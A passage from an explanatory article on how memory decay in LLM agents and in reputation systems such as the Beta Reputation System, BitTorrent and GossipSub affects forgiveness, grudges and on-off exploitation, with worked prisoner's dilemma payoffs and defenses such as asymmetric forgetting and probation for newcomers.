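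The table compares the betrayal, rated 10, with ordinary favors by the same partner, rated 2. It assumes a long memory stream and the same relevance for every entry.

| Memory of the partner | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betrayal, not retrieved for months | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.80 |
| Betrayal, retrieved a week ago | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.23 |
| Favor from this hour | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.91 |
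| Favor from a week ago, not retrieved since | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.34 |

Even after months without retrieval, the betrayal outranks any favor that the agent last retrieved more than a day ago. Once the agent retrieves the betrayal, its recency score returns to 1, and for the next 18 days it outranks every favor, even one from the same hour. Much like a person ruminating, an agent that meets its partner at least every 18 days will retrieve the betrayal at every meeting and reset its recency score each time, so the memory never fades.

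Relevance is the weakest part of this argument. The score compares texts, so a conversation with the partner about groceries may retrieve memories of groceries instead of the betrayal. The importance rating also measures how poignant an event is rather than how bad it is, so a moving apology could keep being recalled for as long as the offence. A partner that reforms quietly doesn't get this benefit, because each of its good acts looks mundane.

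The ranking can also make a partner's record look worse than it is. Suppose a partner has defected in 5 of 100 dealings, and the agent rates each defection 8 and each favor 2. If the two meet every few days and the prompt has room for ten memories, the prompt will contain five defections and five favors. An agent that judged its partner by the share of defections in the prompt would estimate a defection rate of 50% instead of 5%. Agents in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, by contrast, saw recent rounds in their true proportions.

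Villagers also write "reflections", general conclusions drawn from their memories. They write them when the importance ratings of recent events total more than 150, about two or three times a day, so one betrayal adds more to this total than several favors would. Each reflection is stored as a separate memory and can outlast the memories of the events it was drawn from, as written notes may in other agents. But *Generative Agents* stores a link from each reflection to the entries that the model cited as evidence, so a designer could find conclusions based on a forgiven offence.

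### Memories that strengthen with use

Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, gave a companion chatbot a memory that follows a forgetting curve from psychology:

R = e^(−t/S)

R is how much of a memory remains, t is the time since the chatbot last recalled it, and S is the memory's strength, which starts at 1. Each recall adds 1 to S and resets t to zero.

A betrayal starts with the same strength in memory as a remark about the weather. If t counts days, retention of a betrayal that the chatbot never recalls falls to 37% after one day and to less than 0.01% after ten. If the chatbot recalls it at ten meetings, S rises to 11, and retention is still 40% ten days after the last meeting. The system therefore rewards a partner for staying away instead of making amends, because the memory of the betrayal almost disappears after ten days of absence, but each meeting may revive it.

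Zhong and colleagues also had the chatbot summarize each user's personality and past events. Both summaries go into the prompt of every conversation, so they too could outlast the memory of an offence.

Later systems add more factors that make a memory last. In *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), a memory's strength, S, rises with its importance, its emotional salience, the number of confirmations and the logarithm of the number of times the agent has accessed it. The system classes a memory as forgotten once R falls to 5%, which takes about three times S. If all the weights in the formula are 1, a mundane event with an importance of 0.2 and a salience of 0.1 that the agent never accesses lasts 0.9 units of time. A betrayal that scores 1 on both and that the agent has accessed ten times lasts about 13 units, nearly 15 times as long.

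*FadeMem* (2026) adjusts how fast a memory decays based on its relevance, how often the agent uses it and temporal patterns. It also uses a language model to resolve conflicts between memories, which might help a reformed partner if the model replaces "breaks agreements" with newer evidence instead of keeping both. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) stores memories as a network of linked items and removes obsolete or little-used ones while preserving the structure of relationships between items.

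As an alternative to exponential decay, *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Huang and colleagues to use a Weibull curve, in which a memory's weight is e^(−(t/η)^κ). The scale η sets how long memories last. A shape κ below 1 makes them fade quickly at first and slowly later, as people's grudges did in the studies by McCullough and colleagues. With κ at about 0.37 and a suitable scale, the Weibull curve stays within about a point of their logarithmic curve from day 7 to day 91. But Huang and colleagues also count time from the last successful retrieval, so a partner the agent keeps meeting could again revive its own bad record. The simplest remedy is to count a memory's age from the event itself and, like Cairn, let only new evidence strengthen it.

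The published tests of these systems mostly concern goals other than forgiveness. Zhong and colleagues tested the chatbot's memory with 194 questions about ten days of conversations with 15 simulated users, and used conversations with real users to illustrate its empathy. *FadeMem* improved retrieval and reasoning on three benchmarks while using 45% less storage, and leaves memories shared among several agents to future work. *FSFM* (2026) argues for forgetting on grounds of security and privacy as well as efficiency. Alqithami's benchmark, as summarized in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, covers cost, privacy and the coherence of an agent's story. These evaluations do not measure whether an agent cooperates again after a partner has wronged it, so a system could score well on all of them and still preserve grudges.

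### Forgetting factors in trust scores

Systems that rate sellers or machines keep a number instead of a text, which makes the effect of decay easier to calculate. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, add up positive feedback r and negative feedback s, and rate each participant from −1 to 1:

rating = (r − s)/(r + s + 2)

The 2 keeps the ratings of newcomers close to zero. When new feedback arrives, the system multiplies both existing totals by a forgetting factor λ, which works like the decay factor d described earlier. At λ = 1 the system forgets nothing, and at λ = 0 only the latest feedback counts. Jøsang and Ismail suggest choosing λ based on how fast participants are likely to change.

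Suppose a seller gets 25 positive ratings and then only negative ones. With λ = 1, the seller's overall rating falls below zero after 26 negative ratings, but with λ = 0.9 it takes only seven. As in the earlier example of a partner that turns bad, forgetting speeds up the response.

Forgetting also limits how much trust anyone can earn, however well they behave, because a system that remembers little has too little evidence to support a high rating. A seller with a perfect record approaches a rating of 1/(3 − 2λ), which is 0.98 for λ = 0.99, 0.83 for λ = 0.9 and 0.33 for λ = 0.

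These totals fade only when new feedback arrives, so an offender cannot clear its record by waiting, as it could in *MemoryBank* and other systems where records fade with time. The choice between the two methods matters most for agents that rarely deal with each other, since one pair may play thousands of rounds in a month and another pair only one.

BitTorrent, a protocol for sharing files, has a much shorter memory. In Bram Cohen's original design, each computer sends data to the few others that have sent it data fastest over about the last 20 seconds. It also sends data to one other computer regardless of that computer's past behavior, and picks a new one every 30 seconds. This free trial serves the same purpose as forgiveness in generous tit-for-tat. It lets newcomers with nothing to offer get started, and it can restart an exchange between two computers that have both stopped sending.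 A computer that never sends anything can also collect free trials, so the protocol limits how many it gives.

### Fading peer scores in GossipSub

The blockchain networks Ethereum and Filecoin have to pass messages quickly among thousands of computers, some of which may belong to attackers. In *GossipSub*, Vyzovitis, Napora and colleagues (2020) describe the protocol they built for this. Each computer exchanges full messages with a small group of neighbors, called its mesh, and scores every neighbor. Prompt delivery raises the score, while invalid messages and failures to deliver lower it. A neighbor whose score falls below zero loses its place in the mesh and has to wait, usually a minute, before asking to return.

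The counters behind the score decay at regular intervals so that no peer keeps a very good or very bad score permanently. In an example from Vyzovitis and colleagues, a counter loses 10% every second, so it halves in under seven seconds. Peers do not share their scores, because sharing would let groups of attackers vouch for each other.

Vyzovitis and colleagues recognized that penalties can fade too soon. When attackers control a very large number of peers, a victim may keep replacing one bad neighbor with another until the first one's penalties have disappeared and it is eligible again. GossipSub regularly checks the median score in the mesh and, if it is low, brings in neighbors that score above the median, so it does not rely on a longer memory alone.

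In another attack, hostile peers behave well until they have good scores, then all stop passing on messages at the same time. No record of past behavior can reveal this plan in advance. A score can only make the preparation difficult and the response fast. Vyzovitis and colleagues tested the protocol with 1,000 honest peers and 4,000 hostile ones, and it withstood every attack they considered.

In *Formal Model-Driven Analysis of Resilience of GossipSub to Attacks from Misbehaving Peers*, Kumar, von Hippel and colleagues (2022) modeled the protocol mathematically and used a theorem prover to check whether bad behavior always lowers a peer's score. With Ethereum's settings at the time, it did not. A peer could refuse to pass on any messages on certain topics and keep a positive score indefinitely, because good marks elsewhere outweighed the penalty. The Ethereum Foundation agreed with the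 findings and began work on a fix. Slower fading would not have helped, because the peer's score stayed positive even while it was misbehaving.

A system can also make the opposite mistake and punish honest peers. Li, Albrecht and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Gossip Protocols in Modern Blockchains*, found that GossipSub holds up fairly well against attackers that keep changing which peers they control. But if its operators misjudge how many messages to expect or how long they take to arrive, it may disconnect honest peers too. An honest peer on a slow connection then looks like one that is withholding messages, which is another example of the problem of noise.

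### Alternating good and bad behavior

A partner that knows a record will fade can defect, behave well until the record clears, and defect again. Computer network researchers call this an on-off attack. *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks* (2014) describes peers that alternate between sending clean and corrupted pieces of video. They stay above the trust threshold because the system has to tolerate some corrupted pieces from honest peers with poor connections.

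Chae, DiPippo and Sun (2015), in *Trust management for defending on-off attacks*, describe the same dilemma for wireless sensors. A sensor that has made an honest error needs a way to regain trust, but an attacker can use the same route by disguising its misconduct as honest errors. They propose a scheme to distinguish honest errors from disguised misconduct, and report that it did so in simulations.

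People can also build up a good reputation and then use it to commit one large fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings because they had rated each other favorably and made some honest sales. Jøsang and Ismail's system can give more weight to feedback on more valuable deals, so that a hundred small honest sales do not earn a seller the trust needed for one very large sale.

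Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, describe the strategy as alternating between "building and milking reputation". They treat a peer as building reputation when it behaves better than its score suggests, and as milking it when it behaves worse. A good scoring rule requires a lot of good behavior to build a reputation and limits what a peer can gain by exploiting it. If the system keeps only a short history, misconduct soon drops out of the record, and a peer can rebuild its reputation with little good behavior.

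A simulation in *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (2019) shows how easily a machine can regain trust after abusing it. The machine did five tasks honestly and reached a trust score of 0.8165. Its score dropped quickly when it began giving false feedback, but four more tasks brought it back to 0.8045. The score recovered much more slowly when the researchers added a forgetting factor and a circuit breaker that reacted to the first sign of abuse. They added both at the same time, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

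### What the exploiter gains

We can use the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs to calculate how much such a partner can earn. Suppose again that an agent cooperates whenever the weighted share of defections in its memory is below 0.2, and that its partner has cooperated for the first 100 rounds.

If the agent keeps a full log, the partner can defect 24 times in a row without losing the agent's cooperation, because defections then make up 24/124, or 19.4%, of the log. The partner earns 120 points in those rounds instead of 72. A 25th defection also earns 5 points, but it brings the share to exactly 20% and ends the agent's cooperation. A more patient partner does better by defecting in every fifth round. Its 100 earlier rounds of cooperation keep the share below 20% forever, so it earns 34 points in every ten rounds, compared with 30 for steady cooperation, while the agent earns only 24.

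With a ten-round window, the partner can defect once in every ten rounds. It earns 5 points once and 3 points nine times, or 32, while the agent gets 27. A second defection in the same ten rounds would put two in the window, and the agent would stop cooperating until the older one left it.

With decay at d = 0.8, the weights of all past rounds add up to just under 5, so a new defection makes up slightly more than a fifth of the total. The agent defects in the next round. If the partner cooperates in that round, the share falls to about 0.16 and the agent cooperates again. A partner that defects once in ten rounds therefore gets 5 points, then 0, then 3 in each of the other eight rounds, for a total of 29. It would earn 30 by always cooperating.

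In this example, the agent that forgets fastest is the hardest to exploit. If the agent keeps a full log, a partner can build up a record of good behavior and later defect without punishment, whereas under fast decay the partner's past good behavior counts for almost nothing. The result also depends on the threshold of 0.2. The next table shows what the partner earns in ten rounds if it spaces its defections evenly and defects as often as it can without punishment. A figure of 30 means the agent punishes every defection, so the partner does best by cooperating.

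| Memory | Tolerates a share below 0.1 | Below 0.2 | Below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full log, after 100 good rounds | 32 | 34 | 36 |
| Ten-round window | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| Decay, d = 0.9 | 30 | 32.9 | 35 |
| Decay, d = 0.8 | 30 | 30 | 34 |

Raising the tolerance from 0.2 to 0.3 makes the agent with the fastest decay as easy to exploit as the agent with the full log was at 0.2. How easily a partner can exploit an agent therefore depends on the agent's tolerance as well as how quickly it forgets. Designers who worry only about forgetting may lengthen the agent's memory and make it easier to exploit.

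A strict threshold also punishes honest partners for their mistakes. Suppose a partner always means to cooperate, but 5% of its moves go wrong. With a ten-round window and a tolerance of 0.1, the agent defects if it sees a single mistake in the window, which happens in about 40% of rounds. With a tolerance of 0.2, it defects in about 9%. The higher tolerance makes it easier to cooperate with error-prone partners, but it lets an exploiter earn 2 extra points in ten rounds.

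### Letting bad acts fade more slowly

The usual defense against on-off exploitation is to make trust easier to lose than to regain. The 2014 streaming scheme counts as resistant only if corrupted pieces lower a peer's score by more than the same number of clean pieces raises it. *On the Importance of Trust in Next-Generation Networked CPS Systems* (2021) uses two forgetting factors and applies the smaller one to good conduct, so that a peer's good record fades faster than its bad one. *On-Off Attacks Mitigation against Trust Systems in Wireless Sensor Networks* includes a penalty for past misbehavior in the trust score. *Semiring Trust Model Based on Adaptive Forgetting Scheme* uses adaptive forgetting instead, and its model resisted on-off attacks in simulation.

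The blockchain network Flow has this asymmetry in its default settings. According to Flow's *GossipSub App Specific Score*, a peer's credit for delivering messages halves every minute, while its count of invalid messages falls by only 1% a minute and takes 69 minutes to halve. The penalty is the square of the count, so one invalid message subtracts one point and ten subtract 100. This rule tolerates an honest peer's occasional error but soon penalizes repeated errors heavily.

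The same idea works in the prisoner's dilemma example if each defection loses only 5% of its weight per round, while each cooperative round still loses 20% and the tolerance stays at 0.2. A partner that defects once every 50 rounds loses one round of cooperation each time. A partner that defects every tenth round loses one round of cooperation after the first defection and six after the second. After the third, the agent does not cooperate again as long as the partner keeps to this pattern. When good and bad rounds decayed at the same rate, the agent punished each of these defections for a single round.

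The agent can now distinguish rare defections from a habit, although each record still consists of two running totals. It cannot, however, distinguish a habitual exploiter from an honest partner that makes a mistake in every tenth round. With the asymmetry, a partner that reforms after 50 straight defections would have to cooperate for 53 rounds before the agent responded, compared with eight if everything faded at the faster rate and 201 with a full log.

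Srivatsa and colleagues score a peer on its recent conduct, its longer history and the difference between the two, and they give more weight to a decline than to an improvement. Suppose recent conduct and history each have a weight of 0.5, while the difference has a weight of 0.9 for a decline and 0.1 for an improvement. A peer with a history of 0.9 and recent conduct of 0.5 then scores 0.34, and one with a history of 0.5 and recent conduct of 0.9 scores 0.74. A plain average would give both 0.70.

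They also found a way to keep a long history with little storage. Their system stores the latest period exactly and summarizes older ones over spans of two, four, eight and so on, so that ten numbers cover 1,023 periods. Old misconduct becomes blurred but does not vanish at a fixed date, so an exploiter cannot simply wait for its record to drop out, as it could if the system kept only a fixed window of recent periods.

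An agent with a full log can look for patterns that are lost in an average. If a partner defects mainly on the most valuable deals, or always after its score has recovered, it is probably not making random mistakes. Detecting these patterns requires the date and size of each deal.

### Returning under a new name

None of these measures helps if a partner can discard its identity. Jøsang and Ismail point out that a dishonest participant can change its name whenever it gets a bad reputation. They leave this problem unsolved and assume that some other mechanism checks each participant's identity.

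If an agent cooperates with strangers, a partner that takes a new name after each defection earns 5 points in every round instead of 3. A penalty of more than 2 points for each new identity removes the gain. Flow gives a penalty of 100 points to any peer whose identity is not on its list, which is enough for other peers to ignore its messages. GossipSub itself penalizes large numbers of peers that connect from the same internet address. docs.rs' *Struct gossipsub::PeerScoreParams* also lists a setting for how long to keep a peer's record after it disconnects, which stops the peer from clearing its score by leaving briefly and returning under the same name.

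An agent can also put strangers on probation by defecting in the first round and cooperating in the second only if the newcomer cooperated in the first. A partner that keeps changing its name then gets 0 points followed by 5, an average of 2.5 per round, which is less than the 3 it would earn by keeping its name and cooperating. An honest newcomer loses 3 points once. However, two agents that both put strangers on probation would defect against each other in the first round, and both would fail the test. Probation therefore works best where newcomers join a group of established members and know that they have to cooperate first.
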